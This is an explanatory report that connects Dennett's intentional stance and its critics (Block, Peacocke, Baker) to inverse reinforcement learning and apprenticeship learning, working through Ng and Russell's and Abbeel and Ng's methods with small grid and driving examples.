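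David Lewis published his own account of radical interpretation in 1974. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. She should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, given his history, and that make sense of what he does. Unlike Davidson, who began with sentences, Lewis preferred to settle beliefs and desires first and then use them to interpret the language. He also identified beliefs and desires with whatever inner states play the causal roles that common sense gives them, which makes him a realist in a way that Dennett is not. If two very different interpretations of Karl satisfied every known constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints, while Dennett would be prepared to conclude that no further fact could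 decide between them.

Jerry Fodor is a more demanding realist. He holds that beliefs and desires involve sentence-like structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". On this view, everyday psychology works because a hidden, orderly process produces behaviour, and various kinds of interference then obscure it. The program that printed the bar codes worked the same way, making perfect bars and then adding noise.

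Dennett makes the same kind of picture by a different process. He prints dots that cluster loosely around five positions, then repeatedly drops a small window onto the picture at random and gives all the dots inside it the majority's colour. Fairly sharp bars gradually appear, although no part of the process contained sharp bars. Likewise, beliefs may seem to have precise contents because people report them in words, while the states of the brain are much less sharply defined. Dennett did expect some version of the language of thought to turn out correct, because nobody had another good explanation of how a finite brain copes with so many possible situations. But he complained that its supporters confuse two empirical claims. The first is that there is a pattern in people's behaviour, which is beyond serious doubt. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain produces it, which is a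 further question.

Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, also admires the predictive power of everyday psychology. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will stop talking about beliefs and desires, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett replies that a more accurate description may be too cumbersome to use, and he offers to take bets against Churchland's prediction. But an eliminativist can accept Dennett's test and still deny that the pattern in human behaviour is a pattern of *beliefs*. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries, and the pattern in those positions was real, even though the epicycles he used to explain it did not exist. To answer this objection, Dennett has to add that having beliefs consists in showing such a pattern, which is the interpretivist claim again.

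### Right behaviour, wrong inside

The best-known challenge to that claim is a thought experiment in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Only finitely many conversations could be typed by two people in an hour. Block imagines that programmers pick out all those in which one party replies sensibly and store them in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints the next line. It does the same at every later turn. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

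His target was the behaviourist view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, but his argument can be adapted to beliefs and goals:

1. If having beliefs and goals consists in being predictable from the intentional stance, then anything that behaves exactly like a believer has them.
2. A machine that only looks up stored responses could behave exactly like a believer.
3. Such a machine would not have beliefs or goals.
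4. Therefore having beliefs and goals does not consist in being predictable from the stance.

Block's second premise covers actions as well as conversation. He argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different inputs, so programmers could in principle store a response to every sequence of inputs it might receive. He supports the third premise with cases such as that of a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Spectators can't judge the man's own ability from his brilliant games.

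The practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett similarly says that his apparently shallow test "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". The number of cases to store grows so fast that nothing could pass the test across a wide range of situations without a rich internal organisation.

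Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his opponents are trying to say what intelligence is. If they amend the definition to exclude machines that rely on an enormous search, they admit that the process inside matters. This seems right, and it equally damages Dennett's claim if he meant it as a definition. But Dennett can fall back on the weaker claim that any system people actually meet and can predict this well will have the right sort of organisation. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what counts, not its inner processing. A defender of Dennett could also deny the third premise, but would then have to say that a list of stored replies can have beliefs.

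Block's argument does not affect the neutral claim. Anyone talking to the machine would predict its replies best by asking what Aunt Bertha thinks and wants. Those replies would even contain a real pattern by the test in *Real Patterns*, because a description of Aunt Bertha is far shorter than the list inside the machine.

Christopher Peacocke described a case in 1983 in which a computer on Mars uses radio to control a body that looks and moves like a human being's. The computer stores what a typical person would do in response to any stimulus after any history. The body therefore acts like a person in every situation, and an observer using the intentional stance can predict its behavior just as well as a person's. Peacocke thinks the body clearly has no beliefs or desires. If he is right, being predictable in this way is not enough for having them.

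We can attribute beliefs even when a body is controlled from a distance. In his story *Where Am I?*, Dennett imagined that surgeons had moved his brain to a vat, from which it controlled his body by radio. Readers still attribute beliefs to the person who consists of the brain and the body together. A defender of Dennett can likewise attribute beliefs to the body and the computer together, but she then has to answer Block's objection, because this computer works from stored responses.

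Peacocke's case does show a practical risk in using the stance. An observer can predict a system well and still be wrong about whose goals she has found. Someone may predict a remotely piloted drone very well from what it "wants", but the wants are the pilot's. If another pilot took over, those predictions might suddenly fail even though the drone itself had not changed.

### Martians who know only physics

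In *True Believers*, Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's example of Martians who are perfect physicists. They can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat from its mechanism. Nozick suggests that people would then not be believers from the Martians' point of view. If so, believing would not be an objective property, and people would count as believers only for observers with limited powers of calculation.

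Dennett accepts that the Martians could make all these predictions, but he argues that they would still have missed something. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. He or another broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements and had almost the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a fact about the world. They could calculate what would follow from each alternative set of movements, but to say what the alternatives have in common, they would have to mention something like an order for shares.

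In another example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and cannot understand how the human did it with so little information. Dennett admits a flaw in the example: a Martian who competes against a human already treats him as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He suggests that the human could avoid this by disguising himself as a Martian, but he thinks the flaw is instructive. Beings who observe, predict and communicate have to treat themselves and one another as believers, so the Martians must at least have the concept of a believer.

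This is a good answer to the sceptic who said that goals are useful only to those who calculate slowly, because the broker's many possible movements would have the same thing in common however fast anyone could calculate. The answer is less effective against a fictionalist, who can agree that the Martians have missed a pattern and still say that "belief" is a convenient label for it. Neither view gives human observers a reason to stop using the stance, since they cannot do the Martians' calculations.

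### Whether interpretation needs an interpreter

Taking a stance is itself something that an agent decides to do, and this seems to create a regress:

1. A system has beliefs and goals only if someone interprets it from the intentional stance.
2. Anyone who interprets a system must already have beliefs and goals.
3. So the interpreter has beliefs and goals only if someone else interprets her, and that person needs a further interpreter, without end.

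The regress depends on the first premise, which Dennett does not accept. He says people are free to take the stance or not, but whether it *would* succeed if someone took it is an objective fact. A person alone on an island would still have beliefs, because an interpreter, if there were one, could use them to predict her behavior. *Real Patterns* makes the same assumption when it counts a pattern as real even if nobody ever finds the shorter description.

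This stops the regress, but it leaves a circle in the explanation. Dennett explains belief in terms of what a possible interpreter could predict, but only believers interpret. Talking only about the lengths of descriptions would avoid mentioning an interpreter, but it wouldn't distinguish belief from other compressible patterns, such as a printed bar code. It is hard to say which patterns are patterns of belief without using ideas such as acting for a reason. Even describing the behaviour to be predicted may presuppose mental states. Block notes that the motions of throwing could, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get rid of ants. The circle is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to define belief in purely physical terms, but it is harmless to someone who only wants to predict what a system will do, since she can use her own beliefs without having a theory of them.

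Baker (1988), in *Saving Belief*, argues that intentional concepts cannot be reduced to non-intentional ones, that people cannot do without them, and that they need no foundation in physics. She therefore defends neither Fodor nor Churchland. Gall (2014) draws on her arguments and Dennett's to oppose Fodor's view of beliefs as inner causes. But Baker also argues that Dennett equivocates, because the way he uses his theory's key concepts does not match the official theory. She concludes that his instrumentalism does not give him a real alternative to either finding beliefs in the physical world or denying that there are any.

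The charge has some force against the earlier writings, in which Dennett used an instrumentalist label for a position that treated some systems as genuine believers. *Real Patterns*, published three years after Baker's book, is more consistent, but only by stretching other concepts, including causation. If a belief is only part of the best interpretation of a person, it may seem odd to say that it made her do something. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will come to believe that lunch is free, and its meaning will matter more than its colour. He holds that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. A philosopher who thinks that causes must be particular states in the brain can accept the prediction but will reject this conclusion,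 and will say that Dennett has kept the word "belief" but given up what made beliefs worth positing.

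## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the narrow question of which goals would make sense of a system's behaviour. Even a philosopher who thinks that only inner states can be causes may want to know this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer assumes that the behaviour is optimal before looking at any data.

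The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he suggested using it to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell also had a practical use in mind, in which an engineer infers a reward function from a skilled demonstrator's behaviour and uses it to train a machine.

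Russell argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. Suppose someone swaps the controls of the three-square system, so that the command "right" now moves it left. If the system keeps its old policy, it will end up in the left-hand square. A reward function that favours the right-hand square still applies, and anyone who knows about the swap can use it to work out the new commands.

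The observer in the original version of the problem assumes optimality and needs to know the whole Markov decision process except its reward function. She sees the mouse go right and looks for wants that would make this the best thing to do. This reverses the part of Dennett's method in which the observer predicts from the mouse's needs that it will go right. Her answer is therefore open to Dennett's complaint about the lectern, unless it also predicts behaviour that she did not use to infer it.

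### Earlier inverse problems

Economists had been inferring preferences from choices since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson proposed the approach now known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, her choice reveals that she likes apples at least as much. The economist has to know what she could afford, just as the observer in IRL has to know which actions were available. The shopper's choices must also be consistent. If she strictly prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, no ranking of the three fruits can explain what she buys.

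Engineers met the same kind of problem in designing controllers. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a control law, a rule for adjusting a machine in response to measurements. He asked which performance indices, or ways of scoring the machine's behaviour, would make that law optimal. For linear systems with a single control and a quadratic score, he found explicit conditions that an optimal law must meet.

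Kreindler and Jameson (1972) then allowed the score to include a term that multiplies the machine's state by the control. They showed that, with this term, every linear system with nondynamic feedback (roughly, one whose controller responds only to the present state) is optimal for some score. Knowing that such a controller is optimal for some score therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other controller of this kind.

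Because of this history, Bagnell (2015) prefers the name "inverse optimal control". A reinforcement learning system usually has to discover how its environment works, whereas the inverse problem normally takes the environment as known. "Inverse reinforcement learning" is still the usual name.

### The optimality condition

Ng and Russell found a test for whether a given policy is optimal under a given reward function. It is easiest to state for a policy that takes the same action, *a*₁, in every state. As Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out, this loses no generality, because the observer can relabel the actions so that whatever the policy does in a state counts as *a*₁. The policy is optimal exactly when

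(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

for every other action *a*. The symbols mean the following:

- *R* is the reward function, written as a column with one number for each state.
- *P*ₐ₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the system takes action *a*₁. *P*ₐ is the same table for action *a*.
- γ is the discount factor.
- *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
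- The raised −1 means the inverse of the matrix in brackets. This inverse exists whenever γ is less than 1.
- "≥ 0" means that every number in the resulting column is zero or more.

The inverse matrix equals *I* + γ*P*ₐ₁ + γ²*P*ₐ₁² + …, so it counts the visits that the system will make to each state, with later visits discounted. These are the counts for the three-square system when it always moves right and γ is 0.9:

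| Starting square | Visits to left | Visits to middle | Visits to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| middle | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| right | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Multiplying these counts by the rewards gives the value of each square. The middle square, for example, is worth *r*_middle + 9*r*_right. The rest of the formula compares the square the system reaches by moving right with the square it would reach by moving left. If moving right always leads to a square at least as valuable, the system cannot gain by departing from its policy for one step. A standard result about Markov decision processes then guarantees that no other policy does better.

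On the right-hand square, moving right keeps the system where it is, and moving left takes it to the middle. The right-hand square must therefore be worth at least as much as the middle one, which means that 10*r*_right ≥ *r*_middle + 9*r*_right. This simplifies to

*r*_right ≥ *r*_middle.

On the left-hand square, the system chooses between going to the middle and staying put. Comparing the values of those two squares gives

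0.9*r*_right + 0.1*r*_middle ≥ *r*_left.

The comparison for the middle square adds nothing, because it follows from these two inequalities.

The inequality for the left-hand square accounts for the reward lost by crossing the middle. Suppose the rewards are 0.95 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The right-hand square is slightly better than the left-hand one, but a system that starts on the left collects 9.5 by staying there and only 9.05 by crossing. "Always right" is therefore not optimal, so this reward function does not satisfy the inequality.

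Both observers' interpretations from the start of the report pass. The reward function (0, 0, 1) represents wanting the right-hand square, and (−1, 0, 0) represents avoiding the left-hand one. The sceptic who doubted that the system wanted anything can offer (0, 0, 0), which passes because every policy is optimal when nothing is rewarded. Even though the observer knows everything about how the system behaves on these squares, about 32 per cent of the candidates still pass if every combination of three numbers between −1 and 1 counts equally.

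### Behaviour that no goal explains

The reward function (0, 0, 0) satisfies the condition for every policy, so every policy is optimal for at least one reward function. For some policies, though, the condition rules out any reward function that doesn't reward all three squares equally. Imagine a system that stays on the left-hand square if it starts there, but otherwise moves back and forth between the middle and the right. It chooses left over middle when it is on the left, right over left when it is in the middle, and middle over right when it is on the right. These choices are circular, like the shopper's preferences among apples, pears and plums, so they can all be optimal only if the three squares have equal value, which requires equal rewards.

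There are eight ways to assign one move to each of the three squares, and two of them are circular in this sense. Each of the other six is the only optimal policy for some reward function. In a world this small, assuming that the system pursues a fixed goal therefore rules out only two of the eight policies.

The method can also fail when behaviour is more complicated. Zhu and colleagues warn that if an animal pursues one subgoal and then another, its choices may conflict, and the calculation is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They suggest dividing the record into periods and inferring a separate reward function for each. Their example is a snake on a 48-by-48 grid that chases a reward, which reappears at a random place each time the snake reaches it. They gave the algorithm the times when the reward moved. This is reasonable in a demonstration, but an observer free to choose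 the dividing points could make almost any behaviour look purposeful.

### How the linear program picks a goal

Usually, many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, that they considered requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one. This excludes (0, 0, 0) but allows reward functions almost identical to it. On the three squares, for example, (0, 0, 0.001) makes "always right" the only optimal policy.

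Ng and Russell instead preferred reward functions that make the observed policy look much better than the alternatives. For each state, they measured the margin between the observed action and the next best one. On the three squares, where there is only one alternative, this is the value of the square that the system reaches by moving right minus the value of the one it would reach by moving left:

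- on the left-hand square, the margin is 0.9*r*_right + 0.1*r*_middle − *r*_left;
- on the middle square, it is 1.9*r*_right − 0.9*r*_middle − *r*_left;
- on the right-hand square, it is *r*_right − *r*_middle.

These add up to 3.8*r*_right − 1.8*r*_middle − 2*r*_left. The observer could make the total as large as she liked by scaling up all the rewards, so she has to limit them, here to between −1 and 1. Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they regarded small rewards as simpler, and this kind of penalty tends to leave only a few states with a nonzero reward.

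The result is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve efficiently even when there are many states. The three-square version is easy to solve by hand. Raising *r*_right from 0 to 1 adds 3.8 to the total margin and costs λ, so it is worth doing only if λ is below 3.8. Lowering *r*_left to −1 adds 2 at the same cost, and lowering *r*_middle to −1 adds 1.8. The best reward function therefore depends on λ:

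| Penalty λ | Rewards (left, middle, right) | Goal in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | likes the right-hand square and dislikes the others |
| between 1.8 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | likes the right, dislikes the left and is neutral about the middle |
| between 2 and 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | wants the right-hand square |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | wants nothing |

An observer who sets λ to 0 will report that the system likes one square and dislikes two. If she sets λ to 3, she will report one desire, and at 4 she will report none. The system behaves the same way each time, so the reports differ only because she chose different values of λ.

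The rewards (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) express the same preference. Adding 1 to every number in the first set and then halving the results gives the second, and neither operation changes which policies are best on these squares. The rewards (−1, 0, 1) express a different preference because the middle square's reward is halfway between the other two. A system that wants nothing would have no reason to move right.

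The program does not select (−1, 0, 0), the interpretation that the system is avoiding the left-hand square, for any value of λ. Its total margin is 2, compared with 3.8 for (0, 0, 1), and both have the same penalty. The avoidance interpretation has zero margin on the right-hand square, because a system that only wanted to avoid the left could just as well step back to the middle and return. The system never takes that step back, which is some evidence against this interpretation. But the evidence is weak if the system has some habit for breaking ties, and the circuit that always issues the command "right" would produce the same pattern.

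Ng and Russell noticed that the recovered reward changes abruptly to zero once λ passes a critical value, and Vaidyanath reports that the best setting is just below it. Zhu and colleagues prove that this critical value exists and give a formula for it, which comes to 3.8 for the three squares. Setting λ just below 3.8 would give (0, 0, 1), which most people would probably have guessed. This rule saves the observer from choosing λ arbitrarily, but it works by favouring simple goals, and she would need a separate reason to think the system's goals are simple.

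The limit on the size of the rewards matters less. Zhu and colleagues note that changing it alters the size of the nonzero rewards but not which states have them. If the observer had allowed rewards of up to 100, she would have found a reward of 100 for the right-hand square, but she should not conclude that the system wants it a hundred times as much.

### Larger worlds and incomplete records

A separate reward for every state becomes impractical when there are millions of states, and impossible when position or speed varies continuously. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore describes each state by a set of features, which the observer chooses. The reward function is a weighted sum:

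*R*(*s*) = α₁φ₁(*s*) + α₂φ₂(*s*) + … + α_*d*φ_*d*(*s*)

Each φ is a feature of state *s*, such as a car's speed, and each α is a weight that the algorithm has to find. The observer cannot check the optimality condition at infinitely many states, so she checks it at a large sample. With her features, there may be no weights that meet the condition at every sampled state, so the algorithm permits violations but counts a negative margin double.

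Features let the observer extend a reward function to states the system has never visited, but her predictions then depend on which features she chooses. If someone adds a fourth square at the right-hand end of the row and her only feature is "on the third square", she again predicts that the system will turn back. If her feature is instead distance from the left-hand wall, a reward function of (0, 0.5, 1) fits the original squares and extends to 1.5 on the new one, so she predicts that the system will carry on to the new wall. Both reward functions fit everything that happened on the original three squares, so the record gives her no reason to prefer either feature.

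The third algorithm is for an observer who has only a sample of the system's journeys and not its full policy. It works by repeatedly comparing the system with artificial competitors:

1. Estimate how much of each feature the system accumulates by averaging over its recorded journeys, with later steps discounted.
2. Generate a random policy and estimate the same quantities for it by simulation.
3. Find the weights that make the observed system outperform this competitor by as much as possible.
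4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the set of competitors.
5. Find new weights that favour the observed system over the whole set, and repeat until the results are good enough.

The observer no longer needs a table of transition probabilities, but she still needs a simulator to test the competing policies. She must also solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round, which can take a long time. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng later showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward function.

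### The grid world and the mountain car

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small problems whose true reward functions they knew. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a re-implementation of the work by the programmer Shaz-5, describes one in which a system crosses a five-by-five grid from the lower left corner to the upper right. The system can move in four directions, but on 30 per cent of its moves it goes in a random direction. The algorithm receives the policy and the transition probabilities and has to recover the rewards. In Ng and Russell's version, only one square carried a reward. The Gradient reproduces their finding that the estimated reward function became simpler as λ increased. Shaz-5 also closely approximated the true rewards.

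Zhu and colleagues give more precise results for a 16-by-16 grid, on which the system can also stay where it is and 10 per cent of its moves are random. They set λ to 2 and solved the program in 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85, where 1 means that they are proportional and a random guess scores about 0. An optimal policy computed from the recovered rewards matched the original in 94 per cent of the states. The program only accepts reward functions under which the original policy is optimal, so the mismatches presumably arose because the recovered rewards left some actions tied, or so nearly tied that rounding errors determined which was chosen.

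Ng and Russell tested the algorithm that works from sampled journeys on a continuous square with sides one unit long, instead of the grid. Each action moved the system 0.2 units, plus some noise, and the reward was 1 in a small region at one corner and 0 everywhere else. The features were smooth bumps spread over the square. Shaz-5 describes the recovered solutions only as reasonable and gives no number, so their quality is hard to assess.

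The mountain car was a harder test of whether the algorithm could separate a goal from the means of reaching it. In this standard problem, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top. An observer who assumed that the car wanted to be wherever it was heading would at first attribute the wrong goal. An algorithm that has the transition function can infer that backing up is useful only because it helps the car reach the top.

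Ng and Russell let the inferred reward depend on the car's position but not its speed, using 26 bump-shaped features along the track. In Shaz-5's re-implementation, the inferred reward captured the structure of the true one. Restricting it to position helped because whether the car has reached the top depends only on where it is. Someone studying an unfamiliar animal would have to choose the features without knowing what the animal's reward depended on, and would have no true reward function to check the result against.

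## Apprenticeship learning and the expert's unknown goal

An engineer who watches a skilled driver may only want to build a machine that drives as well, without needing to know the driver's goal. Abbeel and Ng designed a method called apprenticeship learning for this problem. A machine (the apprentice) observes a demonstrator (the expert) and learns to perform about as well by the expert's own standard, even if it never identifies that standard.

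Abbeel and Ng started from the difficulty of putting a goal into numbers, as in the example of the merging car. Drivers trade off speed, following distance, the safety of pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not trust themselves to write down a reward function for driving well, which is much harder than showing the machine how to drive.

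### Feature expectations

As in Ng and Russell's method for large worlds, the reward is a weighted sum of features the engineer chooses. Each feature φ is a number between 0 and 1, and might record whether the car has just hit another car. Nobody knows the expert's true weights, *w*\*, but the method assumes their absolute values add up to at most 1.

The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted amounts of each feature that it is expected to accumulate:

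μ(π) = E[ φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + … ]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a list of *k* numbers, one for each feature. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, *w*\*·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

With the three squares, the engineer could use one feature per square, equal to 1 when the system is on that square and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations are then the discounted visit counts worked out earlier, which are (1, 0.9, 8.1) for a system that starts on the left and always moves right. In a larger world, the engineer estimates them from recorded journeys.

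### Guessing rewards until the expert has no lead

The apprentice has a model of the environment but not the reward. Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded journeys, it starts with a random policy and builds a list of policies to compare with the expert's. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the largest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is no larger than ε, a tolerance the engineer sets.

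Abbeel and Ng require the squares of the weights to sum to at most 1, which makes finding the weights a quadratic program instead of a linear one. They also give a simpler version of the algorithm that needs no quadratic program, and prove that both versions always stop. Their bound on the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

On the three squares, suppose the random policy is "always left", which never leaves the left-hand square and has feature expectations of (10, 0, 0). The expert's lead over it is largest with weights of about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67), which describe a system that likes the right-hand square, dislikes the left and hardly cares about the middle. The best policy for these weights is "always right", which matches the expert exactly, so the apprentice stops.

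If the random policy had instead gone back and forth between the left and middle squares, the weights would have been about (−0.43, −0.39, 0.82), which describe a system that dislikes the left and middle squares almost equally. The apprentice would still have learned "always right", but its guess about what the expert wants depends on the policy it started with.

When the apprentice stops, for any weights in the allowed range, at least one policy on the list scores no more than ε below the expert's. At least one policy is therefore nearly as good as the expert's by the expert's own standard, but the engineer doesn't know which. She can inspect the candidates and choose one she likes, or the apprentice can pick a policy at random at the start of each journey, with odds that bring its average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

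### Why the apprentice does not need the true reward

The guarantee for this mixture takes one line. If μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations and μ for the apprentice's, the difference between their values is

|*w*\*·μ − *w*\*·μ_E| = |*w*\*·(μ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖*w*\*‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The double bars mean length. The first inequality follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a weighted sum cannot exceed the length of the weights times the length of the list they multiply. The last step holds because the true weights have a length of at most 1 and the apprentice's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's.

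This argument does not use the weights that the apprentice guessed. The bound holds for every reward function in the assumed class, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng accordingly write that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function".

In this case, a goal attribution succeeds without being true. If the expert on the three squares only wanted to avoid the left-hand square, both of the apprentice's guesses were wrong, because both included a liking for the right-hand square. But the policy they led to avoided the left-hand square exactly as well as the expert's did.

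The argument also doesn't require the expert to be optimal, or even to have a goal. The expert on the three squares could be the circuit that always issues the command "right". The apprentice would still guess the same rewards and learn the same policy, so the apprentice's success can't be evidence that the expert wanted anything.

This differs from the success Dennett had in mind, because a learner can match the expert's totals without predicting her moves. Two drivers might each spend half their time in the middle lane but change lanes at different moments. The standard for success depends on how the reward will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that the inferred preferences need to be the demonstrator's own if IRL is used to understand her, but that this is not fundamentally necessary if it is used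 to imitate her.

### Sixty-four regions and five drivers

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had about a one in ten chance of carrying a reward, and the method used one feature per region. As on Ng and Russell's smaller grid, 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction. The apprentice learned from journeys by an expert with an optimal policy and came close to the expert's performance after only a few. It needed fewer still when the engineer specified which regions carried rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

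With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical formula requires far more journeys, about 100,000, to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the apprentice comes within a tenth of the largest possible value.

The second test was a driving simulator with a three-lane highway. The car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could steer into any lane or off the road on either side. It could not brake, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles of driving, for two minutes each:

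- nice: avoid collisions above all, and prefer lanes further to the right;
- nasty: hit as many cars as possible;
- right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars there;
- right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars in the right lane;
- middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore everyone else.

After 30 rounds for each style, a person inspected the candidate policies and chose one. The table gives the results for two of the features. Each driver's lane figures add up to one, so they are roughly shares of driving time.

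| Style | Collisions: expert | Collisions: apprentice | Collisions: weight | Right lane: expert | Right lane: apprentice | Right lane: weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | 0.0576 |
| right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 | 0.0929 |
| right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 | 0.0590 |
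| middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.5099 |

The apprentice appeared to learn every driving style, but this was judged by eye because there was no true reward function to score it against. The weights on collisions seem to match the drivers' goals closely. They are negative for the two drivers who avoided crashes, clearly positive for the two who sought them, and close to zero for the one who ignored other cars. But Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and say only that the values generally make intuitive sense.

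Some of the weights show why the warning matters. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or the right lane, so her driving gives no evidence of which she disliked more. Yet the weights were −0.2765 for the left and −0.5099 for the right. The difference can only have come from the policies the apprentice compared her with. The right-lane-nasty driver spent 71 per cent of her time off the road on the right, but being there had a slightly lower weight than being in the right lane. Presumably the weights on distances to other cars compensated for this.

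### Copying the expert's actions

An engineer could also use direct imitation, or behaviour cloning, which trains a machine to copy the expert's action in each state without inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng compared their apprentice on the grid with a simple copier that repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. This copier needed far more demonstrations than the apprentice. Two other copiers learned one pattern of moves for each region. They did better at first but never reached the expert's level, because the best move varies within a region.

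The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of reward inference, because the apprentice knew how the grid worked and could calculate what to do in squares the expert had never visited, while the copiers had only the demonstrations.

Knowing the environment also helps with a weakness of copying. A copier that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation the expert never met, where it is likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the standard result. If the copier errs at a rate of ε in the situations the expert met, the best possible bound on its mistakes over *T* steps grows with *T*²ε. If it can practise in the environment and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, the bound grows only with *T*ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the two bounds are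 10 and 0.1, up to a constant factor.

The apprentice is arguably an imitator too. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the guessed reward function as a classifier trained to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far. The apprentice then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. Christiano concludes that the method can never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the features capture. He is right about the mixture of policies, but a single policy from the list can do better. The nasty apprentice, for example, hit more cars than its demonstrator, although two minutes of driving is a short sample.

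### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object to this guarantee because an apprentice that matches a poor expert will do almost as poorly. They assume that the engineer knows whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. She can then define the features so that more of each is better, which makes all the true weights positive or zero.

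They treat learning as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights. The apprentice tries to maximise its lead over the expert, and the opponent tries to minimise it:

*v*\* = max over policies of min over weights of [ *w*·μ − *w*·μ_E ]

This lead is never negative. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the apprentice loses nothing by choosing before the opponent. If it chose second, it could pick the best policy for the opponent's weights, and that policy would be at least as good as the expert's under those weights. The apprentice's score is therefore guaranteed to be at least the expert's plus *v*\*, minus a small error. If the apprentice can beat the expert on every feature at once, it does better whatever the true weights are.

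Syed and Schapire's algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worse than the expert. They tested it against Abbeel and Ng's method in a driving simulator. One expert drove fast and didn't care about collisions, averaging 1.1 a second. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice copied both the speed and the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. A "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice copied him exactly, but Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road.

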